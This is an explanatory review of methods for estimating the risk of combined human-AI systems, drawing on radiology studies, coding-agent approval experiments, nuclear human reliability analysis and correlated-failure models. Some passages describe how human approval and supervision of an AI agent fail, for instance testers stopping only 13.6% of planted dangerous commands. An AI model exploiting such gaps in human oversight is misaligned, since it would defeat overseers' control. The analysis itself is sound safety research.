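# Measuring the risk of systems that combine human operators and AI: methods and open research questions

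## What a hybrid human-AI system is and what its risk means

A hybrid human-AI system consists of one or more people and one or more AI components whose combined behaviour produces the outcome that matters. Examples include a doctor reading scans with diagnostic software and a programmer approving a coding agent's commands. In *Human-AI hybrids in safety-critical systems*, Ali, Thinh and colleagues (2025) describe the aim as adding to human ability rather than replacing it. They study air traffic management, and report that it still makes limited use of such systems because the stakes are high and AI behaves unpredictably. The human operator may take the AI's advice, approve its actions, monitor it or take over when it fails. The system's overall risk is hard to estimate because the operator and the AI each change how the other fails.

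### Why two error rates do not give a third

*The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) compared radiologists' reports at one centre in Budapest with the output of BoneView, a commercial program that marks suspected fractures on X-rays. In the first half of November 2023, before the radiologists had access to the program, they missed 68 of 621 fractures, or 11%. The researchers later ran the program on the same images, and it missed 76, or 12%. Only 5 fractures were missed by both the radiologists and the program.

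The error rates of the radiologist and the program don't determine how many the two would have missed working together. A radiologist who accepted every correct mark the program made and kept every correct finding of their own would have missed 5. One who resolved every disagreement the wrong way would have missed 139, or 22%. Even that wide range rests on the strong assumption that having the program does not change how carefully the radiologist looks.

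By February 2024 the radiologists could consult the program whenever they chose. They missed 57 of 567 fractures, or 10%, which is statistically indistinguishable from their November rate. According to the study's counts, the program detected all 57. Multiplying the two November miss rates would have predicted a miss rate of about 1.3%. The comparison is limited because the February patients were different people, the program performed better that month, and nobody recorded whether a radiologist had opened its output for a given image. The study therefore cannot show whether radiologists dismissed the program's correct marks or never saw them, which anyone trying to fix the system would need to know.

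An AI that is strong at one part of a task sometimes improves people's performance on another part. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception*, tested software that looks for intussusception, a bowel obstruction in small children in which one stretch of bowel slides into the next. On its own, the software found 82% of the cases. Three radiologists found 50% without it and 48% with it. However, the share of unaffected children they correctly cleared rose from 77% to 93% with the software, and most of that gain came from the least experienced radiologist. Three radiologists are a very small sample, but it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this pattern from the separate scores of the software and the radiologists.

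### Four ways to divide the work

The errors a person can make depend on the job the system leaves to them. In the Budapest hospital, the AI advises and a radiologist decides. Radiologists also overlook fractures without software, but the AI's advice adds new ways for a report to be wrong. The radiologist can accept a false mark, assume that no mark means no fracture, or dismiss a correct mark.

In some hybrid systems, a person must approve the AI's action before it happens. For example, Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask for its user's permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), but this proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary ones.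 They stopped it 13.6% of the time, and less often the longer the session had run. This rate may not carry over to people working on their own code, since the testers were not, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing the requests with an automatic check. Still, approval clearly adds the risk that users will say yes by reflex. A more careful user can also read a command closely and approve it without knowing what it will do.

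Under supervision, the AI acts without asking and the person watches. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who runs three or four sessions of the agent in parallel and checks in when he needs to. Nothing alerts him when a mistake happens, so he has to notice it in time while his attention is on another session. Supervision of older automation has failed with fatal results. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system fired on a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as threats, and three people died. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, calls the human oversight in that case nominal. The crews had the authority to refuse, but their training had not adequately stressed checking the classification independently.

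In a handover, a person has to take over when the machine can no longer do the work. When ice disabled the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disengaged and the crew's actions did not match the manual recovery needed. Stein warns against attributing the accident solely to reliance on automation, but it does show how a handover adds risk. The person receives control at a difficult moment, perhaps without a clear picture of what has happened, and has had little chance to practise the necessary skills because the work is usually automated.

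A single product can use more than one of these arrangements. In its automatic mode, Claude Code puts each action through a software check while the user supervises. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, a handover returns the user to approving actions, though they may have spent the last hour on something else. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses a finer scale of five user roles: operator (in a narrower sense of the word), collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It argues that developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the AI's capability. If this is right, a risk estimate applies only to a model in a particular arrangement.

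People's work does not always match their written job description. AI that does well on familiar data can perform poorly on slightly different data, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that people may then unexpectedly take on new functions, including watching for attempts to fool the system. An analyst who models only the official duties will miss that work and the errors people make in it.

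### Risk and hazard

The definition of risk that nuclear engineers use comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? Each possible course of events becomes a scenario $s_i$ with a probability $p_i$ and a measure of damage $x_i$, and the risk is the complete set of these triplets:

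$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

Kaplan and Garrick represented risk as a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that bad. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, they thought a family of curves was necessary. They rejected the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it discards the information a decision-maker most needs. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of one death and a one-in-a-million chance of a thousand deaths have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick used "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, which lets an analyst assign probabilities to events too rare to count.

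In these terms, the Budapest study gives a scenario and its frequency but not its consequences. In the scenario, the program detects a real fracture and the radiologist's report leaves it out. In February, this happened with 57 of 567 fractures. The researchers did not sort the results by location or by how far the bone had shifted, so a hairline crack in the wrist counts the same as a broken hip.

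Critics of an early reactor study argued that its result could not be trusted because any list of scenarios is finite, while the real list is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point but replied that it applies equally to every alternative to building the reactor. They proposed adding a category for "everything else" and arguing openly about its probability. The objection is especially strong for hybrid systems, because an analyst who lists "the AI errs" and "the person errs" can easily forget the radiologist who would have found the fracture alone but stopped looking because the program had marked nothing.

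Kaplan and Garrick distinguished risk from hazard, which they used to mean the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, for example, and crossing it in a rowboat carries far more risk than crossing it in a liner. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing hazards in complex systems, defines a hazard more strictly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. Two aircraft closer together than the minimum separation are in a hazardous state even if they pass without touching. Under this definition, "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" are possible causes of a hazard rather than hazards themselves.

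The stricter definition suits hybrid systems well because it describes the hazard without assuming which part of the system caused it. If the hazard is that a patient goes home with an unreported fracture, the cause could be the software, the radiologist or the queue of waiting patients. An analyst who starts from "the AI misses a fracture" has already limited the search for causes to the software.

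### Automation bias

Aviation researchers first described automation bias, the best-known way in which a machine changes human error. Automation bias is undue reliance on automated output, and Stein divides it into two forms. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the machine raised no alert. In an error of commission, the operator follows wrong guidance even though other evidence contradicts it. Experience reduces this bias but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of even very experienced mammogram readers from 82% to 46%.

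Omission is harder to see because nothing happens. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied it by treating the reader and a prompting tool as components of one system and examining how often the reader fails when the tool has failed. An earlier clinical trial had found that the prompts made no significant difference on average, but it contained too few of the tool's misses to answer this question. So the researchers assembled 60 cases with 30 cancers, 20 of which the tool had missed. Readers with the tool found fewer cancers than a separate group who read the same films without it, and the gap was widest for cancers on films the tool had left entirely unmarked.

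Alberdi and colleagues offered two explanations. Readers may have searched an unmarked film less thoroughly, or they may have noticed something odd but dismissed it because no prompt appeared there. In the second case, they were using the tool to judge what they had found, although its makers had designed it only to help them search.

The readers may have been reasonable to rely on the absence of prompts. The tool placed about two prompts on an average case, most of them false alarms, so a film with no prompts did carry information. Relying on it could save time and nearly always be right. This makes the word "undue" hard to apply. It also means that counting how often people agree with a machine does not measure automation bias, because agreement is desirable when the machine is correct. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that, in hospital use, radiologists looking for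 blood clots in the lung accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. The acceptance rate alone does not show whether this is omission error or sound judgement.

People can also rely on AI too little. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises work by Agarwal and colleagues, who found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also neglected the overlap between what they saw and what the AI saw. If a shadow on the image misleads both, their agreement is much weaker evidence than two independent opinions. In breast screening, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague, although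 the AI-first arrangement was still less accurate overall. A risk model that assumes people always defer to machines would get these cases wrong.

### What Bye asked the nuclear risk analysts

Nuclear engineering has been quantifying human error for longer than any other field, so it is a good place to ask whether existing methods are adequate. The industry relies on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which models the sequences of events that lead to an accident and combines the probabilities of equipment and human failures. The probabilities of human failure come from human reliability analysis (HRA), a set of methods for identifying possible mistakes and estimating how likely they are. At a conference in Pittsburgh in July 2026, Andreas Bye of the Halden project, a nuclear research programme in Norway, asked whether analysts can still use traditional HRA methods for the human part of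 a system that includes AI. He also asked whether they can analyse the AI by itself or must treat the human-AI team as one system.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, tentatively answers the HRA question. He thinks that methods that start from the person's role should still work, and that AI may bring no new kinds of failure beyond those of ordinary automation, because the role matters more than the technology behind it. He leaves the question about the team more open, but he wants engineers to verify and validate the total system, whatever it contains.

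The mammography result suggests a limit to Bye's optimism. An HRA method may keep its form, but a single error probability for "reader examines film" would not have been enough there, because the readers' chance of failing depended on what the tool had done with that particular film. Bye also asks whether analysts can go on assuming that operators will be able to step in after long inactivity as their role shifts from acting to monitoring. If skills fade, a human error probability that was accurate in the first year of use will no longer be accurate in the tenth.

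Bye also writes that AI engineers may be content with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. A system that is right 94% of the time makes 60,000 errors in a million answers. To reach the nuclear standard, the operators and all other safeguards would together have to stop all but one of those errors, which neither the radiologists nor the paid testers came close to doing.

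The comparison is rough because the 94% is a share of answers, whereas a plant's failure rate may be measured per hour or per demand on a safety system, and many wrong answers would do no harm. The operator also doesn't have to supply the whole factor. Bye prefers to confine the AI to a narrow task with limited inputs and outputs, test it for that task, and base the safety claim on conventional back-up systems. But if the safety claim depends on a person catching the AI's mistakes, someone has to show how often that person catches them.

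### Prediction, measurement and explanation

The evidence on that point differs in kind, mostly because people collect it at different times. Analysts use hazard analysis, expert estimates of human error and risk models before a system is in use. These methods can cover accidents that have never happened, but they depend on what the analysts thought to include. Experiments and operating records provide measurements. Experimenters can plant AI errors and count how many of them people catch, but the setting is artificial. In the mammography study, for example, the tool had missed two thirds of the cancers. Records from real use have the natural mix of cases but often lack important details. In Budapest, for example, nobody knows who looked at the program's output. Accident investigators can reconstruct one course of events closely, but because they start from the harm, they learn little about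 how often the same circumstances ended safely. Different kinds of evidence can also conflict. The National Academies describe an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, for reasons researchers discovered only by going there.

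## How the failures of people and AI combine

The quickest way to estimate how often a person and an AI will both fail is to multiply their separate failure rates. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) does this for laboratory safety. If a researcher working alone notices 80% of hazards, an AI assistant notices 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. By this estimate, adding the assistant cuts the share of hazards missed from 20% to 6%, even though the assistant notices fewer hazards than the researcher.

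Radpour was responding to LabSafety Bench, which tests how well AI models recognise laboratory hazards. The paper concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none exceeded 70% accuracy. That threshold suits an AI that works alone, but it is a poor guide to how useful an AI is as a second check on a fallible person. The check is more useful when the person is performing badly. With the same assistant, a tired researcher on a night shift who would otherwise miss half the hazards would miss only 15%. There is also some reason to expect people and AI to make different mistakes. People miss hazards because they are tired, absorbed in the main task or used to a shortcut that has not hurt anyone yet, and none of these causes applies to a language model.

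A low score for the AI alone cannot prove that a laboratory would be less safe with it. But the 6% figure depends entirely on human and AI errors being independent, and Radpour gives no data to show that they are. Radpour calls correlated errors "the most dangerous regime", giving the example of people who uncritically accept wrong output, and then asserts that an advisory AI's errors stay largely uncorrelated with human lapses of attention.

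If the operator is more likely to fail on the cases on which the AI fails, their failures show dependence, and the multiplication needs a correction:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_H\,p_A + \rho\sqrt{p_H(1-p_H)\,p_A(1-p_A)}$$

Here $p_H$ and $p_A$ are the miss rates of the human and the AI, $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, and the term after the plus sign is the covariance. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.41 between human and AI errors on a set of safety-related judgements. If $\rho$ has the same value here, the pair misses 0.06 + 0.41 × 0.183 = 13.5% of hazards, more than twice the 6% it would miss if the misses were independent. The researcher alone missed 20%, so the assistant lowers the miss rate by 6.5 percentage points rather than 14.

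The human failure rate given AI failure (the share of the AI's errors that the person also gets wrong) rises from 20% to 45%. At a correlation of about 0.76, the AI misses everything the researcher misses, so the assistant provides no benefit. The 0.41 correlation comes from other tasks, so it shows the size of the problem but is not an estimate for any real laboratory. Both calculations assume that the researcher acts on every correct warning, which Radpour admits may not happen. If the researcher acted on seven in ten correct warnings, the combined failure rate would rise from 13.5% to 15.5%.

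### Why separate judges miss the same things

Two judges can fail together without communicating. Software engineers learned this in the 1980s, when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and running the versions side by side. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews these attempts. In one of the best-known experiments, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases. They found overwhelming evidence that the versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

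The explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input $x$. On any one input, two teams' programs fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The average over all inputs is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Multiplying the failure rates leaves out the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance cannot be negative, so multiplication underestimates how often both fail unless every input is equally hard. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, 99% of inputs cause no trouble and all the failures occur on four rare inputs. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. Multiplying the rates gives a 0.0034% chance that two programs fail together, but the correct figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. When one program fails, the input must be one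 of the four hard ones, and the other program fails on those 64% of the time.

The extra versions still helped, even though their failures were dependent. When Knight and Leveson calculated the results of taking the majority answer from groups of three versions, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as a single version, though some groups did worse than some single versions.

A person and an AI presumably differ more than two programmers do. If the AI found easy what people find hard, the covariance could be negative, and the two would fail together less often than the product of their failure rates predicts. Forecasting data show little sign of this. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.96 on questions about future events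 and 0.22 on predictions of the results of social science experiments.

Byun and Wilder also show why the sign matters to someone who does not know how good the AI is. If the AI's forecasts carry at least some information and its errors are not positively correlated with the person's, there is a way of using them that is certain to help. If the correlation is positive, this guarantee survives only when

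$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\mathrm{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

Here $\theta$ is the true value, $\phi_H$ is the person's forecast, $\gamma$ is the largest covariance the errors might have, and $\delta$ is the smallest covariance the AI's forecast might have with the truth. The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's forecasts that is noise. So the more the errors covary, the better the AI has to be and the worse the person has to be.

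The researchers tried to remove the correlation by changing the model's instructions, but it turned negative only once, when they told the model to reason as a contrarian about the social science experiments. The mean squared error of the model's own forecasts rose from 0.0285 to 0.0351, while the error of the cautious combination of human and AI forecasts fell from 0.0051 to 0.0049. The gain is tiny, but it is a case where a less accurate AI made the combined forecast more accurate.

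Overlap does further harm when people neglect it, as the radiologists in the Agarwal study did. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake. A doctor might count a blood test twice, once on reading it and again on hearing advice that draws on it. In the model, advice helps even this doctor when the overlap is small. At intermediate overlap, advice from a weak but informative AI makes the doctor's decisions worse, and advice helps only if the AI is good enough to outweigh the double counting. When the overlap is large, the best arrangement is always for the doctor or the AI to decide alone.

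### A reader and a prompting tool

The calculations with a covariance term still start from how the person performs alone. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) set out to model a person whose performance may change when the machine is present. Their example was a reader who uses the kind of prompting tool tested in the mammography experiment described earlier and decides whether to recall a woman for more tests. They considered only women who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer.

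They began with the way the tool's makers meant people to use it. The reader searches the film alone, looks at the prompts, and then judges every feature that either of them found. Detection works like a room with two smoke alarms, and fails only if both fail. The judging depends on the reader alone. If all the failures are independent, the chance of a missed cancer is

$$P = P_{Mf}\,P_{Hmiss} + P_{Hmisclass}\,(1 - P_{Mf}\,P_{Hmiss})$$

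where $P_{Mf}$ is the chance that the machine fails to prompt the cancer, $P_{Hmiss}$ the chance that the human fails to notice it, and $P_{Hmisclass}$ the chance that the human wrongly dismisses it after one of them has found it.

Engineers use such formulas for hardware, where they can test each part separately and then connect the parts. Strigini and colleagues doubted that this would work for a human reader. Films that are hard for the software may be hard for people too, in which case the formula again needs a covariance term. Readers may search differently when they know that prompts are coming, so the plentiful data on unaided readers may give the wrong value for $P_{Hmiss}$. A reader may also judge a feature differently depending on who found it. Noticing and judging may not be separate steps in the reader's mind, in which case nobody can measure them separately. The later mammography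 experiment supported these doubts, because some readers may have noticed a cancer and dismissed it for lack of a prompt, a kind of failure that the parallel formula leaves out.

So they turned to a model that makes no assumption about how the reader uses the tool:

$$P(Hf) = P(Hf \mid Ms)\,P(Ms) + P(Hf \mid Mf)\,P(Mf)$$

$Hf$ means that the human's final decision is wrong, $Ms$ that the machine succeeded and $Mf$ that it failed. The equation holds however readers respond to the prompts, but both human failure rates have to be measured by observing people using the tool.

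Both rates also vary with the case. In principle every film has its own probabilities, but nobody could estimate them, so the analyst groups similar films into classes and weights each class by $p(x)$, its share of the cases. These shares make up the demand profile, which describes how often each type of case comes up in a given setting:

$$P(Hf) = \sum_x p(x)\,\big[P(Hf \mid Ms, x)\,P(Ms \mid x) + P(Hf \mid Mf, x)\,P(Mf \mid x)\big]$$

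Strigini and colleagues worked through an example with two classes. They invented the numbers but chose realistic orders of magnitude.

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Tool fails to prompt | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses the cancer when the tool prompts it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses the cancer when the tool does not | 18% | 90% |

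For easy cancers, the reader's overall miss rate is 0.14 × 0.93 + 0.18 × 0.07 = 0.143. For difficult ones, it is 0.40 × 0.59 + 0.90 × 0.41 = 0.605. In the trial, where a fifth of the cancers are difficult, readers miss 0.8 × 0.143 + 0.2 × 0.605 = 0.235 of all cancers. In the field, where a tenth are difficult, they miss 0.9 × 0.143 + 0.1 × 0.605 = 0.189. The field rate is lower because a smaller share of the cancers are difficult, not because the reader or the tool has improved.

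The case mix also affects how often people fail when the AI fails, which is 61% of the time in the trial and 46% in the field. The trial's finding that people let through 61% of the AI's errors therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the people, and it does not apply to a hospital with a different mix.

### What a better tool would achieve

Suppose the tool's designers can make it ten times less likely to fail on one class of cancers. The easy class contains nine tenths of the cancers and most of the tool's failures, so it looks like the better choice. These are the results per 1,000 cancers in the field:

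| Tool | Cancers the tool fails to prompt | Cancers the reader misses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 104 | 189 |
| Ten times fewer failures on easy cancers | 47 | 187 |
| Ten times fewer failures on difficult cancers | 67 | 171 |
| No failures at all | 0 | 166 |

Improving the tool on difficult cancers helps readers find 18 more cancers per thousand, while improving it on easy cancers helps them find only 2 more. Readers find most easy cancers with or without a prompt, so extra prompts change little. They miss 90% of difficult cancers when the tool doesn't prompt them, compared with 40% when it does. A buyer who compared the tools without human readers would choose the one improved on easy cancers, because it fails 47 times rather than 67.

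The last row shows the lowest miss rate that improving the tool can achieve if the reader's behavior doesn't change. If the tool never fails, the only cancers missed are those the reader misses despite a correct prompt, and the miss rate is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166. The original tool had correctly prompted about three quarters of the cancers missed with it, so training readers to judge prompted features better could reduce misses more than any upgrade to the tool.

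### The importance index

The difference between the reader's two miss rates decides how much an upgrade is worth. Strigini and colleagues call it the importance index:

$$t(x) = P(Hf \mid Mf, x) - P(Hf \mid Ms, x)$$

It is 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.50 for difficult ones. An index of 1 would mean that the reader is right exactly when the tool is. The reader's miss rate in each class is then $P(Hf \mid Ms, x) + P(Mf \mid x)\,t(x)$, a straight line whose slope is $t(x)$. Averaging over the classes brings in a covariance again, this time between how often the tool fails and how much its failure matters:

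$$P(Hf) = E[P(Hf \mid Ms, x)] + P(Mf)\,E[t(x)] + \mathrm{cov}\big(P(Mf \mid x),\, t(x)\big)$$

With the field numbers, this is 0.166 + 0.009 + 0.014 = 0.189. An analyst who knew only the averages would have predicted 0.175 and overlooked more than half of the misses associated with the tool's failures.

The index $t(x)$ compares readers' results when the tool fails with their results when it works. It includes no comparison with readers who have no tool, so it does not necessarily measure the tool's causal effect. Within a class of equally hard cases, readers who ignored every prompt would have an index of zero even if the tool distracted them.

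A worse problem arises when a class mixes cases of different difficulty. For example, suppose half the cancers in a class are easy to spot, so that the tool and the reader each miss 10% of them, and half are hard to spot, so that each misses 90%. The reader ignores the tool. The reader still misses 82% of the cancers the tool misses, because most of those are hard to spot, and only 18% of the cancers the tool catches. The index is 0.64, although the tool has no influence on the reader. Anyone using these figures to calculate a floor would expect a perfect tool to cut the reader's misses from 50% to 18%, but they would stay at 50%.

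So the floor of 0.166 is trustworthy only if the two classes are fairly uniform. Strigini and colleagues recognised the ambiguity and suggested that "coherence index" might be a better name. They thought resolving the ambiguity could take larger trials, perhaps infeasibly large ones. The group returned to the problem a decade later in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), which reanalysed 50 professionals' readings of 180 mammograms.

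### When a pair beats both its members

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the AI's helps to separate the mistakes they would have made anyway from those they make after seeing its advice. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) build their theory on such records. They code the person's first judgement, the AI's answer and the final decision, in that order, as 1 for right or 0 for wrong, which gives eight reliance patterns. In 101, for example, the person kept a right answer although the AI was wrong. In 100 the person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, which is automation bias. In 011 good advice corrected a mistake, and in 010 the person rejected good advice and stayed wrong.

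Campagner and colleagues ask when the final decisions are more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone, which they call synergy. The answer comes from subtraction. Patterns in which the AI and the final decision are both right cancel out, and so do those in which both are wrong. What remains is

$$\text{final} - \text{AI} = P(101) - P(010) + P(001) - P(110)$$

$$\text{final} - \text{human} = P(011) - P(100) + P(001) - P(110)$$

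Synergy requires both lines to be positive. If people never abandon an answer they share with the AI, patterns 001 and 110 disappear and two conditions remain. Human Correction requires $P(101) > P(010)$, which means that when people override the AI, they are right more often than wrong. Algorithmic Correction requires $P(011) > P(100)$, which means that when people switch to the AI's answer, they correct more errors than they introduce. Because these conditions restate what it means to be more accurate, they cannot predict which pairs will succeed, but they do show which cases to count.

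The theory came with data from seven clinical studies. The last three columns below follow from the published counts.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Final | AI errors left wrong | Right answers given up for wrong advice | Wrong answers kept despite right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 34% | 9% | 84% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71% | 14% | 59% |
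| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 14% | 10% | 19% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 51% | 15% | 63% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 61% | 15% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 37% | 22% | 66% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 36% | 23% |

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, for spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. The X-ray result is the most striking but rests on only 12 images. In the other four studies, the AI outperformed the clinicians by 3 to 11 percentage points, Algorithmic Correction held, and Human Correction failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and argue that a strong AI can erode the human correction that the pair needs to outperform the AI alone.

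The counts are at least as consistent with another explanation, that Human Correction failed because clinicians too readily overrode an AI that was better than they were. "Erosion" suggests that clinicians gave in to the AI, but in these four studies they gave up right answers for wrong advice in only 9% to 15% of the cases where they could have, less often than in two of the three successful studies. Rejecting good advice did much more damage. Clinicians were just as reluctant to accept the AI's advice about ulcerative colitis, but there they were better than the AI, so overriding it usually helped. The condition is also harder to meet with a stronger AI, simply because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject. None of the seven comparisons gave the same clinicians weaker and stronger AIs on the same task, so they cannot show that the AI's strength caused the loss.

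Synergy is also a poor guide to risk. The colorectal pair performed better than either member alone but left 58% of the AI's errors uncorrected. The knee MRI pair left fewer uncorrected, 34%, even though it performed worse than the AI alone. A safety analyst concerned about AI errors reaching patients needs the column that shows the share of AI errors left uncorrected.

A joint failure is a case in which the AI errs and the operator does not correct it. Across the seven studies, clinicians had already made the mistake before seeing the AI's answer in 74% of joint failures. In the other 26%, they abandoned a correct answer. The AI may still have contributed to some of the 74%, because its agreement may have discouraged clinicians from reconsidering. Since all the clinicians had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, these studies could not detect whether clinicians search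 less carefully when no AI prompt appears.

The clinicians' first judgements also allow a check on Radpour's assumption that human and AI errors are independent. The assumption was about right for spinal X-rays and knee MRI, where the correlation between the clinicians' initial errors and the AI's was 0.01 and 0.04, but badly wrong for heart tracings, small-bowel lesions and colorectal lesions, where it was between 0.35 and 0.37. The AI was simulated in five of the seven studies, so its errors may not resemble those of a real product. The correlations for the two real systems were 0.01 and 0.36.

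### People adjust to the machine

All the predictions about upgrades assume that people keep behaving as they did with the old tool. This assumption is the weakest point of the mammography model, as Strigini and colleagues knew. Readers might become complacent as they learn to trust the prompts, or get better at spotting the tool's failures. They might also read differently if cancer became more or less common among the cases. For small upgrades, Strigini and colleagues expected readers' habits to stay fairly steady, because cancers are rare in screening and the tool seldom misses one, so readers would hardly notice the improvement.

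That defence does not cover tools whose mistakes are easy to see. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI, began checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist. Other participants checked less when they were in a hurry or thought little was at stake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a slower change, in which people who read a machine's output adopt its assumptions and their errors come to resemble the machine's. If so, $\rho$ rises with use.

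People can change their behaviour even when the machine stays the same. In an experiment summarised in the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, people raised more false alarms with the two less accurate versions of a mammography tool when they were told how accurate the tool was.

Improving an AI can therefore make the human-AI team perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) points out that an update may raise an AI's accuracy while introducing errors where users had learned to trust it. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models another way this can happen. In its model, users follow their own judgement when they feel confident. When unsure, they accept the AI's answer with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases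 where they are confident.

Suppose that users err on 40% of the cases they are unsure about and the AI errs on 10% of them. If the AI agrees with confident users 90% of the time, users follow it on 90% of the unsure cases, and the error rate on those cases is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 13%. If a redesign halves the AI's errors on those cases but lowers its agreement with confident users to 60%, the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 19%. An analyst who assumed that reliance would stay at 90% would have predicted a fall to 8.5%. The rule for trust is a simplification, and the designs were tested on simulated reliance rather than on people using the AI.

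Strigini and colleagues defended such models against the view that they are useless and only trials in realistic conditions count. They argued that those trials may be infeasible, and that the equation at least lets an analyst include whatever is known about how people respond. In the equation, even a small change in how people respond can cancel the benefit of an upgrade. The upgrade on difficult cancers, for example, cut the field miss rate from 0.189 to 0.171. If it also made readers slightly less careful, so that they missed two more easy cancers in every hundred, the rate would return to 0.189. To tell a miss rate of 14% from one of 16% with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about 5,000 cancers read before the upgrade and another 5,000 after it. Fewer than one in a hundred women screened has cancer, so they would need to screen more than half a million women for each set.

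## Finding what can go wrong: failure taxonomies and hazard analysis

Before a system is in use, analysts can study its design to work out which failures are possible, and therefore which failure rates they will later have to estimate. They can do this with failure taxonomies, which are checklists of the ways something can go wrong, and hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could reach a dangerous state. They can't measure how often the operator fails when the AI does until the system is in use.

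*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. When an aircraft requests an unplanned landing, the AI suggests where to fit it in. The controller can accept the suggestion or follow their own plan.

A real emergency inspired the example. On 21 December 2023, a TUI Boeing 787 that had crossed the Atlantic diverted to Birmingham in high winds. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reports that the crew met windshear (a sudden change in the wind), abandoned their approach and declared a fuel emergency. AeroInside's *TUI B788 at Birmingham on Dec 21st 2023, landed below minimum fuel* reports that the controller knew about the emergency but had a heavy workload and missed the chance to put the 787 ahead of another aircraft.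 The 787 flew a longer route as a result. BBC News' *Out-of-fuel plane made to wait to land* reports that it landed with less than two thirds of its planned minimum fuel.

An AI that recommended landing the 787 first might have helped. The analyst's job is to find the ways a controller and an AI could still leave the plane waiting.

### Two decision loops

Larwood and colleagues draw the controller and the AI as two loops, each with four stages: observe, orient, decide and act. The controller watches the radar and listens to the radio, forms a picture of the traffic, chooses a landing order and instructs the pilots. The AI reads its data, estimates how the traffic will develop, chooses a sequence and displays it. The two loops may run at very different speeds.

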